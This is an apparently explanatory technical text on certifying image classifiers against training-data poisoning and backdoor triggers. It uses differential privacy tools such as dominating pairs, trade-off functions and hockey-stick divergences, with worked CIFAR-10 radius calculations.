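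Liu and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the prediction rule. The attacker has unlimited computing power and may add, remove or alter examples. The defender again estimates p1 and p2 from many trained models. Each model can train on a random subset of the data, which saves time and also reduces the influence of any one example.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), Liu and colleagues reported certificates that tolerate more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier certified defences.

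### The error in the group bound

An appendix to the 2026 work on the primal-dual perspective points out that Liu and colleagues' group bound is wrong. They raised the sampling rate to account for R poisoned examples but kept the largest possible change in the sum of the gradients at one clipping norm. Clipping limits each example separately, so R poisoned examples in the same batch can move the sum by up to R clipping norms. An attacker can get close to that by adding R copies of one image, since identical images have identical gradients.

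The mistake is easiest to see when every example takes part in every step, so that q = 1 and the sampling rate in the formula is 1 for every R. With σ = 3 and α = 2, the formula then gives a divergence of 0.11 per step, whether the attacker poisons one example or 100. But 100 copies of an image whose gradient reaches the clipping norm produce a divergence of 100²/9, or about 1,111, per step. With random batches, the formula still never exceeds 0.11 per step, however many examples the attacker poisons.

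The corrected bound is

D_α ≤ SG(α, 1 − (1 − q)^R, σ/R).

Only the ratio of the movement to the noise matters, so dividing the noise by R has the same effect as multiplying the movement by R. For q = 0.00256, σ = 3 and R = 100, the sampling rate is again about 0.226, but the noise falls from 3 to 0.03. The analysis now treats a poisoned batch as moving the sum by 33 standard deviations instead of a third of one.

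A divergence that is too small produces a radius that is too large. The two bounds are the same at R = 1, but the radii above 1 that Liu and colleagues published from this bound have no valid proof. Neither does the claim that they are more than double those of earlier methods. This does not mean that anyone has an attack that works within those radii, and some may turn out to be correct under a better analysis. The test that turns λ into a certificate is sound, and a defender can still use it with a correct λ. The conference's page for the paper carried no correction in September 2025, but the report of the error came out only in May 2026.

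### Why the corrected bound is too cautious

Under the corrected bound, any batch with a poisoned example counts as if it contained all 100 poisoned examples, even though 88% of such batches in the CIFAR-10 setting contain exactly one.

This makes the bound useless at R = 100. With noise of 0.03, the result of a step would show almost without error whether the batch contained a poisoned photograph. The probability that at least one batch contained one is already 54% after the first three of 3,125 training steps. The bound therefore cannot rule out that an attack changes the label in more than half of all training runs, and a defender who estimates p1 and p2 from a realistic number of models cannot certify anything.

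The damage is smaller for small R but grows quickly with R. At R = 10, the sampling rate is about 0.025 and the noise is 0.3. A poisoned batch therefore counts as moving the sum by more than three standard deviations, although a single poisoned photograph actually moves it by a third of a standard deviation.

### Weighting each batch by its number of poisoned examples

Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) published the remedy in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, two years before anyone reported the error. They count the changed examples in a batch instead of asking only whether it contains any. Their analysis gives a dominating pair, meaning two simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the training step's outputs on any two datasets that differ in the stated way.

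Suppose the attacker removes R₋ examples and adds R₊. Measured in clipping norms, the pair is

P = Σᵢ Binom(i | R₋, q) · N(i, σ²), for i from 0 to R₋, and

Q = Σⱼ Binom(j | R₊, q) · N(−j, σ²), for j from 0 to R₊.

Binom(i | R₋, q) is the probability that exactly i of the R₋ removed examples enter the batch, and N(i, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean i and standard deviation σ. P represents the original dataset and Q the poisoned one. Each example shifts only the distribution for the dataset that contains it, so the removed examples shift P and the added ones shift Q. The shifts have opposite signs because the worst attack pushes the two results apart. If i removed examples and j added ones are drawn, the gap can be as large as i + j clipping norms.

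For an attacker who adds 100 photographs, P is a single Gaussian centred at 0. Q is a mixture with 77.4% of its weight at 0, 19.9% at −1, 2.5% at −2 and almost nothing further out, including a weight of 10⁻²⁵⁹ at −100.

Schuchardt and colleagues prove this by matching batches from the two datasets. They start with a batch drawn from the examples that both datasets share. To get a batch from the original dataset, they add the removed examples to it one at a time, and to get one from the poisoned dataset, they do the same with the added examples. A batch with i removed examples then differs from its counterpart with j added ones by exactly i + j examples, which limits how far apart their gradient sums can be. Finally, they find the gradients that make the mixtures easiest to distinguish. For Gaussian noise, the worst case puts all the changed gradients along one line, which reduces a problem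 with millions of parameters to one dimension.

They also prove that the pair is tight, meaning that nobody can derive a stronger guarantee for the step without more information about the data or the gradients. Getting a larger radius from the same training would require knowledge of the particular dataset or network.

Researchers studying a related kind of private training had conjectured the theorem's result for an attacker who only adds or only removes examples, and a short technical note then proved it for Gaussian noise. Schuchardt and colleagues extend it to any mix of additions and removals, and their method covers other kinds of noise.

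They compare the pair with the best bound that uses only the (ε, δ) guarantees of the noisy step and not the shape of the noise. For R additions, this bound turns ε into

ε′ = ln(1 + (1 − (1 − q)^R) · (e^ε − 1)).

The bound contains the same probability of at least one poisoned example as the Rényi bounds. Its δ is more precise because it averages the δ for one, two or more drawn examples, weighted by the probability of each number. The bound agrees exactly with the dominating pair for R = 1, which explains why nobody had noticed that it is weaker for R of 2 or more.

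### How much the exact count gains

The largest gains over generic group privacy appear when training has many steps. Schuchardt and colleagues considered groups of 16 examples with σ = 5, a sampling rate of 0.001 and a target of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the whole group. Generic group privacy allows fewer than 100 steps of DP-SGD before the guarantee exceeds the target, while the dominating pair allows more than 1,000. In their experiments on MNIST, the additional steps could make an image classifier much more accurate.

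For a single training step, how much the exact analysis improves on generic group privacy depends on the noise and the sampling rate. The improvement was large with σ = 2 and a sampling rate of 0.2. With more noise and a much lower sampling rate, generic group privacy came close to the exact answer, because each example had so little influence that multiplying it by the number of poisoned examples added little error. Small errors at each step still add up over a long training run.

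The dominating pair also shows how far the two Rényi bounds are from the true divergence. The table gives the order-2 divergence of one step in the CIFAR-10 setting when the attacker only adds photographs.

| Photographs added | 2023 bound | Corrected bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000077 | 0.00000077 | 0.00000077 |
| 10 | 0.0000753 | 3.78 | 0.0000772 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1,108 | 0.0079 |

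The 2023 figures are not valid bounds because they are too low, though at this order only by about 3% for 10 photographs and 25% for 100. Treating every poisoned batch as if it contained only one poisoned example is nearly right when poisoned examples rarely share a batch. The corrected bound is valid but overstates the divergence for 100 photographs by a factor of about 140,000.

At order 3, however, the 2023 formula gives 0.0092 for 100 photographs, while the true divergence is at least 771. Nearly all of that comes from the batch that contains all 100 photographs. This batch has a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁹, but its likelihood ratio is so large that the ratio's third power outweighs everything else. Even with the right mixture, Rényi divergence is therefore a poor way to measure the influence of a large group, because an event that will almost certainly never happen can dominate the result.

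Computing δ at every ε avoids this problem, since an event with probability 10⁻²⁵⁹ adds at most 10⁻²⁵⁹ to δ. Schuchardt and colleagues and the work on the primal-dual perspective both do this by numerically combining the dominating pairs of all the steps, and the primal-dual work derives certificates from the result.

The binomial weights, like Abadi and colleagues' proof, rely on batches being drawn independently. If the data are shuffled and split into batches instead, every poisoned example is used exactly once per pass. Schuchardt and colleagues leave that case to future work.

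### Additions and removals

An attacker who can make R changes can divide them between additions and removals in R + 1 ways, and each division has its own dominating pair. The 2026 work certifies a prediction only if it passes the test for every division, so R = 100 requires 101 tests, and computation grows linearly with R.

In all 101 cases, the means of the two distributions are 0.256 clipping norms apart, but the shapes of the distributions depend on the mix of added and removed examples. If the attacker only adds examples, the poisoned distribution is a mixture with a long tail and the original is a single Gaussian. If the attacker only removes examples, the shapes are swapped. With 50 of each, both distributions have tails, which point in opposite directions.

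Testing each division separately never gives a smaller radius than using one privacy guarantee that covers every division. The single guarantee is simpler to compute, but it has to use the worst division at each value of ε, which may be all additions at one value and all removals at another. An actual attacker must choose a single division. In the example that the 2026 work plots, with 100 changes, the separate analysis gives a strictly stronger guarantee.

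The distinction also matters for the Rényi bounds. In both the sketch of the original proof and the corrected proof, the poisoned dataset is the original one plus R extra examples. This covers an attacker who only adds examples and, with the datasets swapped, one who only removes them. Neither argument explicitly covers an attacker who relabels existing images, which amounts to removing the original examples and adding relabeled ones.

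For the dominating pair, replacing m examples is the case with m removals and m additions. A defender concerned only with replacements, for instance because the dataset's size is fixed and known, can test only that case. The gap between the two sides of the pair can then reach 2m clipping norms if every old and new example is drawn.

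## The primal and dual forms of the certificate

A dominating pair of distributions limits how far R changed examples can move the distribution of trained models. To certify a label, a defender must use this pair to compute the lowest probability that the top class can have after the attack. The group-privacy and Rényi bounds lose some precision in this step, but an exact answer exists in two equivalent forms. The primal form uses the error rates of someone trying to tell the two datasets apart, and the dual form uses the smallest δ at every ε.

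### The worst classifier with a given share of the votes

Let P be the distribution of models trained on the data at hand, Q the distribution of models trained on the changed data, and S the set of models that label the test image as a 7. The defender has estimated that P(S) is at least p1, but has no practical way to determine which models are in S. Certification therefore minimizes Q(S) over all sets S with P(S) = p1 and all datasets within the attacker's budget. With two classes, the prediction is safe if this minimum is above one half.

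As a small example, suppose that training can produce only three kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Probability on the original data (P) | Probability on the changed data (Q) | P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 1.33 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

Let p1 = 0.9. The worst set must have probability 90% under P and the lowest possible probability under Q, so it should start with the kinds that have the highest ratio P/Q. Taking A and B gives exactly 90% under P and 60% under Q. Any other choice is worse for the attacker. For example, replacing a quarter of B with C would leave the probability under P unchanged but raise the probability under Q by 32.5 percentage points. For p1 = 0.78, the worst set contains A and 70% of B, and its probability under Q is 51%.

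This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests. The best test between two distributions compares the likelihood ratio P(z)/Q(z) with a threshold. The lemma therefore reduces a search over all classifiers to finding one number, the threshold at which the set it defines has probability p1 under P.

### Trade-off functions

A model's label for an image can be used to test which dataset the model was trained on. Suppose someone sees one trained model and guesses "original data" if it labels the image as a 7 and "changed data" otherwise. A false alarm is guessing "changed data" when the model was trained on the original data, which happens with probability 1 − p1. A missed detection is guessing "original data" when the model was trained on the changed data, which happens with probability Q(S), the quantity the defender wants to bound.

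The lowest possible Q(S) is therefore the smallest missed-detection rate that any test can achieve with a false-alarm rate of 1 − p1. The trade-off function of P and Q gives this minimum for every false-alarm rate α from 0 to 1. In the example, its graph consists of straight lines joining (0, 1), (0.1, 0.6), (0.5, 0.3) and (1, 0).

Every trade-off function slopes downwards. It is also convex, because a tester can choose at random between two tests and so achieve any pair of error rates on the line between theirs. It never rises above 1 − α, since a tester who ignores the model and raises the alarm at random achieves that. If the function equals 1 − α everywhere, the two datasets are indistinguishable. The further it falls below that line, the easier they are to tell apart.

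Wasserman and Zhou connected differential privacy with hypothesis testing in 2010. Dong, Roth and Su used the whole trade-off curve to define privacy in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). A procedure is f-differentially private, or f-DP, if the trade-off function for every pair of neighbouring datasets lies on or above the curve f. For a certificate, neighbouring datasets can be any pair within the attacker's budget, such as datasets that differ by up to R examples.

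Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues used this definition for robustness in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024). If training is f-DP for the changes that an attacker can make, the top class keeps a probability of at least f(1 − p1). The same argument for all the models that do not choose the runner-up shows that the runner-up gets at most 1 − f(p2). The prediction is safe if

f(1 − p1) > 1 − f(p2).

For two Gaussians μ standard deviations apart, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the trade-off function in closed form:

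G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With μ = 1 and p1 = 0.9, the worst classifier outputs the top class whenever the Gaussian result is below Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The attack shifts the distribution up by 1, so the probability of the top class falls to Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61. With two classes, the certificate holds for every μ below 1.28.

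*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) had already used hypothesis testing to certify predictions under Gaussian noise on the test input. According to Rose and Oprea, its certificates were the first of this kind to be provably optimal. Lecuyer and colleagues' earlier certificates for the same noise were valid but smaller, because they relied on an (ε, δ) guarantee. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that their improved analysis did not involve differential privacy. Trade-off functions reconnected the hypothesis-testing approach with differential privacy, since f-DP is a definition of privacy that keeps all the information the optimal test uses.

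### Hockey-stick divergence and the privacy profile

The dual form starts from the ordinary definition of differential privacy. For a given ε, the smallest δ that works for the pair P and Q is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) over all sets S. The set that attains it contains every outcome at which P(z) exceeds e^ε · Q(z), so this, too, is a likelihood-ratio test, as *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) observes. The resulting quantity is the hockey-stick divergence,

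D(P‖Q) = ∫ max{P(z) − e^ε · Q(z), 0} dz.

The hockey-stick divergence is named after the graph of max{x, 0}, which is flat and then turns upwards. The privacy profile δ(ε) is the largest hockey-stick divergence at ε over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. In the example with three kinds of model, δ(0) is 0.3, because A and B together are 30 percentage points more likely under P than under Q.

The trade-off function and the privacy profile describe the same convex curve. Its points determine such a curve, and so do its supporting lines, the straight lines that touch it from below. *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) illustrates a trade-off function using the supporting lines given by its (ε, δ) guarantees. For each ε, the guarantee gives a line of slope −e^(−ε) that meets the horizontal axis at 1 − δ(ε). The curve is the pointwise maximum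 of these lines.

Dong, Roth and Su proved the equivalence for symmetric relations, in which the original and changed datasets can trade places. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues extended it to all relations in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. Let f be the highest curve for which a procedure is f-DP. The two conversions are

δ(ε) = 1 + (f⁻¹)*(−e^ε) and

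f(α) = max over all real ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε) − α).

The maximum over ε may be a limit that no single ε reaches. The inverse f⁻¹(α) is the smallest t for which f(t) ≤ α, and its graph is the graph of f reflected across the diagonal. The star denotes the convex conjugate, g*(y) = max over x of (xy − g(x)), which describes a curve by its supporting lines instead of its points.

The inverse appears because swapping the datasets also swaps false alarms and missed detections. "Remove exactly ten examples" is an asymmetric relation, since its reverse is "add exactly ten examples". In the three-model example with e^ε = 1.5, the smallest δ is 0.05 for the pair (P, Q) and 0.25 for (Q, P). A defender who used the profile for the wrong direction could end up with an invalid certificate. The profile for the reverse relation follows from the original one:

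δ_reverse(ε) = 1 − e^ε · (1 − δ(−ε)).

The values of δ at negative ε therefore give the guarantee in the opposite direction. If the relation is symmetric, the two profiles are the same, f is its own inverse, and the values of δ at nonnegative ε determine the whole curve.

### The certificate from a privacy profile

The certificate itself needs only the definition of δ(ε). For every set S and every ε, P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ(ε), which rearranges to Q(S) ≥ e^(−ε) · (P(S) − δ(ε)). Applied to the top class, this gives a lower bound on its probability after the attack. Applied to all the models that do not choose the runner-up, which have a probability of at least 1 − p2 on the original data, it gives an upper bound on the runner-up. Each bound holds at every ε, so the defender can pick the best ε for each. The prediction is safe if

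max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p2 − δ(ε)) > 1.

This argument proves that the dual certificate is valid. The two maxima equal f(1 − p1) and f(p2) by the conversion between f and δ, so the dual certificate is also exactly as strong as the primal one.

With two classes and p2 = 1 − p1, the two terms are equal, and the test reduces to whether the top class keeps more than one half. For two Gaussians, Rose and Oprea list a closed form for the hockey-stick divergence, which in this notation is

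δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

The table gives the resulting lower bound on the top class for μ = 1 and p1 = 0.9.

| ε | δ(ε) | Lower bound on the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.284 |
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.517 |
| −0.5 | 0.538 | 0.597 |
| −0.78 | 0.620 | 0.611 |
| −1 | 0.679 | 0.601 |
| −2 | 0.867 | 0.240 |

The best bound is 0.61, which equals the primal answer. It occurs at ε ≈ −0.78, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio P/Q at the worst classifier's cut-off of 1.28. At ε = 0 the bound is only 0.52, and positive values of ε give even lower bounds.

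A guarantee with negative ε multiplies the other probability by a number below 1 and compensates with a large δ. This amounts to bounding the error probability from above, whereas a positive ε bounds the top class's probability from below. For example, by the reversal formula, δ = 0.620 at ε = −0.78 corresponds to δ = 0.171 at ε = 0.78 in the opposite direction. An error probability of 0.1 can therefore grow to at most 2.18 · 0.1 + 0.171 ≈ 0.39, which leaves at least 0.61 for the right class. The two methods gave different radii under generic group privacy, but a single maximization now covers both. For two classes and Gaussian distributions, the best ε is negative whenever the certificate holds.

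With more classes, the best ε can be positive for one term and negative for the other. Take p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.05 and μ = 0.5. The top class keeps at least 0.31, with the best bound at ε ≈ 0.13, and the runner-up reaches at most 0.13, with the best bound at ε ≈ −0.70. The two maxima sum to 1.18, so the prediction is safe. For Gaussians the whole test simplifies to

μ < (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))/2,

which allows a shift of up to 0.82 here.

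### What a single (ε, δ) pair loses

Published privacy guarantees usually consist of one ε and one δ. As *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains, such a pair is equivalent to f-DP with one particular curve. For a symmetric relation the curve is

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

It consists of two supporting lines and the horizontal axis. The true curve can lie far above it everywhere except where the lines touch.

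The Gaussian example with μ = 1 satisfies (4.38, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy, where 10⁻⁵ is a common choice of δ. Based on that pair alone, an error probability of 0.1 could grow by a factor of 80, so a prediction with p1 = 0.9 cannot be certified. Certifying a two-class prediction would require p1 above 0.994, whereas with the full curve p1 only has to exceed 0.841.

A single pair gives the exact bound if its line touches the curve at the point corresponding to the prediction's p1. For p1 = 0.9, the pair (0.78, 0.171) gives the exact bound of 0.61. For p1 = 0.99, the same pair gives only 0.81, although the top class's probability remains at least 0.91. A defender certifies thousands of test images with different values of p1, and each may need a different point on the profile.

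### A training run on 50,000 images

Computing the certified radius for Saxena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting (eight passes, 3,125 steps) requires the trade-off function for the whole run.

Trade-off functions have an exact rule for combining steps. If one step has the pair (P₁, Q₁) and another has (P₂, Q₂), the combination has the pair of joint distributions of both results. For Gaussian steps, the shifts then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

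μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

Lyu and colleagues used this rule to certify defences that process a test image in several noisy steps, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones. Two steps, each with noise √2 times as large, give the same certified radius as one step with the original noise, even if the second step depends on the result of the first.

Each DP-SGD step draws a random batch, so its dominating pair includes a mixture and the step is not exactly Gaussian. Saxena and colleagues observe, however, that at a low sampling rate q and a high noise level σ, the step behaves much like a Gaussian step with standard deviation σ/q. Here σ/q is about 1,172 clipping norms, so one changed example shifts a step by about 0.00085 standard deviations. Over 3,125 steps, these shifts compose to μ ≈ 0.048 per changed example, and R changed examples shift the run by about 0.048R.

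With two classes and p1 = 0.9, the shift must stay below 1.28, which allows R = 26, or about 0.05% of the training set. This radius is illustrative arithmetic from the published settings, not a result that Saxena and colleagues reported. For E passes through the data, the same arithmetic gives the general condition

R < σ · Φ⁻¹(p1)/√(qE).

If the models agreed 99% of the time, the radius would be 48. Fifteen passes instead of eight would reduce the radius at p1 = 0.9 from 26 to 19. Doubling the noise would double the limit on R if p1 stayed the same, but more noise usually makes the models agree less.

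The same approximation shows how much each way of using the privacy guarantee loses. The rows below all describe the same training run, with two classes and p1 = 0.9, and the radii are again illustrative calculations.

| What the defender uses | Radius |
|---|---|
| One-example guarantee (0.152, 10⁻⁵) with group privacy, bounding each class separately | 7 |
| The same guarantee, bounding the error | 10 |
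| Rényi divergence for R changes, at its best order | 20 |
| Profile for R changes, at ε = 0 only | 21 |
| One-example guarantee (0.031, 0.0075) with group privacy, bounding the error | 25 |
| Profile for R changes, at every ε | 26 |

The fifth row shows that generic group privacy can be stronger than the first two rows suggest. Much of the loss comes from using a δ chosen to protect people's privacy. A δ of 0.0075 is 375 divided by the number of images, which is a weak privacy guarantee for anyone whose photograph is in the dataset. For a certificate, a larger δ is worthwhile if it reduces ε enough. The best pair of ε and δ depends on p1, but using the full profile removes the need to guess it.

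The radius of 26 is not a certificate because it relies on an approximation. For ten changed examples, the exact order-2 Rényi divergence per step is about 6% higher than the Gaussian approximation. A correction of that size raises the shift for 26 examples from 1.24 to about 1.28, almost exactly the limit, so an exact calculation could give a radius of 25.

For actual certificates, Saxena and colleagues compute the profile numerically. When steps combine, their log-likelihood ratios add, so a program can put each step's distribution of this ratio on a grid and combine the grids. They use a method from Google's differential privacy library that returns an upper bound on δ(ε). A slightly loose bound may shrink the certified radius, but the certificate stays valid. The dual form is more practical here because the primal rule for combining steps, though just as exact, gives no formula that one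 can evaluate for sampled Gaussian steps.

### Splitting the threat into additions and removals

Testing each mix of additions and removals with its own profile can certify more than testing a single profile that takes the largest δ over all mixes at each ε. In the three-model example, suppose that the table's distributions P and Q are the worst pair for an attacker who removes examples, and that the same pair in reverse order is the worst for an attacker who adds them. With p1 = 0.78, the top class keeps a probability of at least 0.51 after removals and at least 0.63 after additions. Both exceed one half, so a two-class prediction is certified. A single profile that covers both cases has δ = 0.3 at ε = 0, which gives a bound of 0.48. No other ε gives a better bound, so the single profile cannot certify the prediction.

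Whichever case the attacker chooses, the top class's probability is at least the lower of the two trade-off curves. The curves cross, and their minimum is not convex around the crossing. A privacy profile records only the straight lines that lie below both curves, so it cannot represent this non-convex part. Converting the single profile back to a trade-off function replaces that part with a straight segment, which lies below the true minimum.

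Saxena and colleagues prove that splitting gains nothing if one pair of datasets is the worst at every ε, because that pair's trade-off function is already convex and equals the curve from the undivided profile. For example, when Gaussian noise is added to a test image, any image at the maximum allowed distance is a worst case for every ε, so smaller distances don't need separate treatment.

For DP-SGD, the gain depends on the noise. Saxena and colleagues plot a strict improvement for 100 changes, using the sampling rate from CIFAR-10 but noise of only 0.05 clipping norms. Their training runs use 3 clipping norms, 60 times as much. At that level, each mix of additions and removals behaves almost like the same Gaussian shift, so the curves nearly coincide and the split probably adds little to the radius.

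Schuchardt and colleagues' dominating pair is exact for each mix, so further splitting cannot help. Saxena and colleagues therefore call their certificate for DP-SGD tight in the black-box sense, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities and the description of the randomized procedure alone. Beyond that radius, some combination of data, gradients and classifier fits everything the defender knows and would change the prediction.

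Black-box tightness does not imply that an attack exists on a particular network. The worst-case classifier sorts models by their likelihood ratio, and there is no reason to expect a real image classifier to do this. The worst-case gradients all point along one line, which real images may be unable to produce. The privacy calculation also covers the noisy result of every training step, while a prediction depends only on the final model. A proof that used any of these facts could give a stronger certificate.

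### The same condition from convex optimization

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues derived the hockey-stick condition six years earlier, without privacy theory, in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020). They wanted to certify robustness to test-time attacks with any kind of noise, whereas earlier proofs covered only particular kinds, such as Gaussian. Rose and Oprea restate these results in a form that also covers changes to the training data.

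An f-divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from P by averaging f(Q(z)/P(z)) over P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. This f is unrelated to the trade-off function in f-DP. The hockey-stick divergence and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are both f-divergences, and the latter is the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order approaches 1.

The method replaces the distributions that an attacker can actually produce with a larger set, namely all distributions whose divergences from P stay within chosen limits. The classifier assigns each outcome to the top class, the runner-up or neither, so the whole problem shrinks to three probabilities. Before the attack they are θ = (p1, p2, 1 − p1 − p2). The defender looks for the worst probabilities after the attack, ζ = (ζ₁, ζ₂, ζ₃), by solving

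minimize ζ₁ − ζ₂, subject to ζ₁ + ζ₂ + ζ₃ = 1 and D_i(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ_i for each divergence i.

If the minimum is positive, the top class still ranks first. This small convex program is quick to solve, however large the network is. The noise and the attacker's budget enter the program only through the limits τ_i.

The certificate's strength depends on which divergences the program constrains. In the Gaussian example with μ = 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5. If that is the only constraint and p1 = 0.9, the top class is guaranteed a probability of about 0.505 instead of the exact 0.611, which is just enough for a two-class certificate. In the CIFAR-10 setting, the same constraint would certify R = 21 instead of 26. These results are weaker because the program allows some distributions that satisfy the constraint but that no permitted attack can produce.

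Dvijotham and colleagues proved that hockey-stick divergences remove this loss. The full profile has infinitely many orders, but two well-chosen ones are enough for any given prediction, one for the top class and one for the runner-up. They correspond to the two values of ε at which the maxima in the privacy certificate occur. If the order is β = e^(−ε) and the divergence is reversed so that P comes first, the bound on the top class is e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ(ε)), as before. The 2020 and 2026 certificates are therefore the same condition if the split into cases is dropped.

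Other researchers soon used the program to certify robustness to backdoors. *CRFL* (2021), a certified defence for federated learning, adds noise to the trained model's parameters and applies the same reduction to a limited set of distributions over parameters.

The difficulty was computing the hockey-stick limits. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues called the use of all hockey-stick divergences infeasible in practice. They quoted Dvijotham and colleagues' admission that these divergences are generally hard to estimate. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore used them only for Gaussian noise and relied on Rényi and Kullback–Leibler divergences elsewhere. Meanwhile, privacy researchers had been computing hockey-stick divergences because the δ of a private training run is one. Their dominating pairs and numerical methods supply the limits for thousands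 of DP-SGD steps, which Dvijotham and colleagues had no practical way to calculate.

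## Certifying against the trigger and the poisoned data together

The certificates described so far allow the training data to change but keep the test image fixed. A backdoor attacker changes both. Researchers have used the term "backdoor robustness" for two different guarantees. Saxena and colleagues reserve it for the stronger one, which covers a joint change to the training data and the test input, and point out that some published backdoor certificates do not cover such a change.

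### Two guarantees for one image

One classifier is trained on clean data and another on poisoned data. Each classifies a handwritten 7 and a copy of it with a bright pixel in the corner, which gives four predictions.

| | Plain 7 | 7 with the bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | A | B |
| Trained on poisoned data | C | D |

In a successful backdoor attack, A, B and C are all "7", and D is the attacker's label, say "5".

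In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that D = B. This would mean that the classifier gives the triggered image the same label it would have given without the backdoor patterns in its training data, so planting them gains the attacker nothing. This is a training-only certificate for the triggered image. A training-only certificate for the plain 7 proves that C = A, which offers little protection against a backdoor attacker, who wants ordinary predictions to stay as they were.

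A joint certificate for the plain 7 with budgets R and ρ proves that D = A for every change to at most R training examples and every trigger of size at most ρ. The attacker may also use only the trigger or only the poisoned data, so B and C must equal A as well.

The two guarantees can give different results when the clean classifier itself misclassifies the triggered image. Suppose the bright pixel makes both classifiers output "1" for this 7. Then D = B, so a training-only certificate can hold for the wrong label. No valid joint certificate can exist, because B differs from A. This is an ordinary evasion attack, which requires no poisoning.

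Weber and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover damage caused by the false labels alone, because the comparison dataset, as their formulas define it, lacks the backdoor patterns but keeps the attacker's labels. Private training does cover this damage.

### When a training-only certificate is enough

If the attacker cannot alter the test inputs, D and B never arise, and the defender needs only C = A. If the attacker can, D = B is enough for any trigger that a clean classifier would ignore. For example, a clean traffic-sign classifier presumably still recognizes most stop signs with a small sticker on them. A training-only certificate can cover even a large, conspicuous trigger that would exceed any realistic ρ, because the proof does not depend on comparing the triggered image with the plain one.

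However, the certificate has to be for the image that carries the trigger. A defender can compute one for each image as it arrives, without knowing whether it has a trigger. This is harder before deployment, because the defender has only clean test images, and training-only certificates for those images do not cover triggered versions of them, whereas joint certificates do. If 70% of clean test images are correctly classified and have a joint certificate for R = 10 and some ρ, then accuracy on the test images is still at least 70% after triggers of size up to ρ are added, whatever the triggers look like.

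### Noise in training and noise on the test image

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) was an early step towards certifying against the trigger and the poisoned data together. It treats training a classifier and using it on a test example as one function, and adds noise to both the training data and the test example. This worked in principle on a subset of MNIST, but the smoothing methods of the time had limited effectiveness.

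Saxena and colleagues keep the single function but get the randomness in training from DP-SGD. Their procedure trains a model privately, adds Gaussian noise to the test image and classifies the noisy copy with the model. The probabilities p1 and p2 are now taken over both the randomness in training and the noise added to the image.

The proof treats the model and the noisy image as the output of one private procedure, whose input is the training set and the test image. The label is computed from this output, so the post-processing property applies as before. But the trigger is now a change to the procedure's input, and the noise on the image limits the trigger's effect.

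The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihoods with and without the attack. The noise on the image is independent of the noise in training, so the losses of the two stages add, as they do for separate training steps. The privacy loss distribution describes how the loss varies when the outcome comes from the original data. Because the stages are independent, the distribution of their total loss is the convolution of their separate distributions.

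Let the noise added to the test image have standard deviation σ_test in every pixel, and suppose the trigger moves the image by a Euclidean distance of ρ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves the image by a distance of 1. Only the noise along the direction of the trigger affects how well the noisy images with and without the trigger can be told apart, so this stage is a Gaussian shift of μ_test = ρ/σ_test, however many pixels the image has.

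The two shifts combine by the same rule as the steps of a training run, because the privacy loss of a Gaussian shift μ is itself Gaussian, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ², and both add up across stages. The total shift is

μ = √(μ_train² + μ_test²).

Rose and Oprea get the same square root for a different defence, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images instead of using DP-SGD. There, the trigger's squared norm is added to the squared norms of the changed training images under the root.

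### A trigger as large as the noise

In the CIFAR-10 setting with 50,000 images, two classes and p1 = 0.9, the total shift must stay below 1.28. With a fixed test image, this allowed 26 changed examples at about 0.048 each. If the attacker also adds a trigger whose norm equals the noise scale, so that μ_test = 1, the training run may shift by at most √(1.28² − 1²) ≈ 0.80, and the radius falls from 26 to 16.

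The next table repeats the calculation for other triggers. Like the earlier radii for this setting, its values are illustrative calculations that treat the training run as Gaussian, not published results.

| Trigger norm divided by noise scale | Joint radius, p1 = 0.9 | Radius from bounding one change after the other, p1 = 0.9 | Joint radius, p1 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 16 | 47 |
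| 1 | 16 | 5 | 44 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 0 | 41 |
| 2 | no certificate | no certificate | 24 |

A small trigger barely reduces the certified radius, because the square of its size is small compared with the square of the limit. The radius shrinks rapidly as the trigger approaches the limit, which is 1.28 times the noise scale for a prediction with p1 = 0.9. A larger trigger could change that prediction even if the training data were clean.

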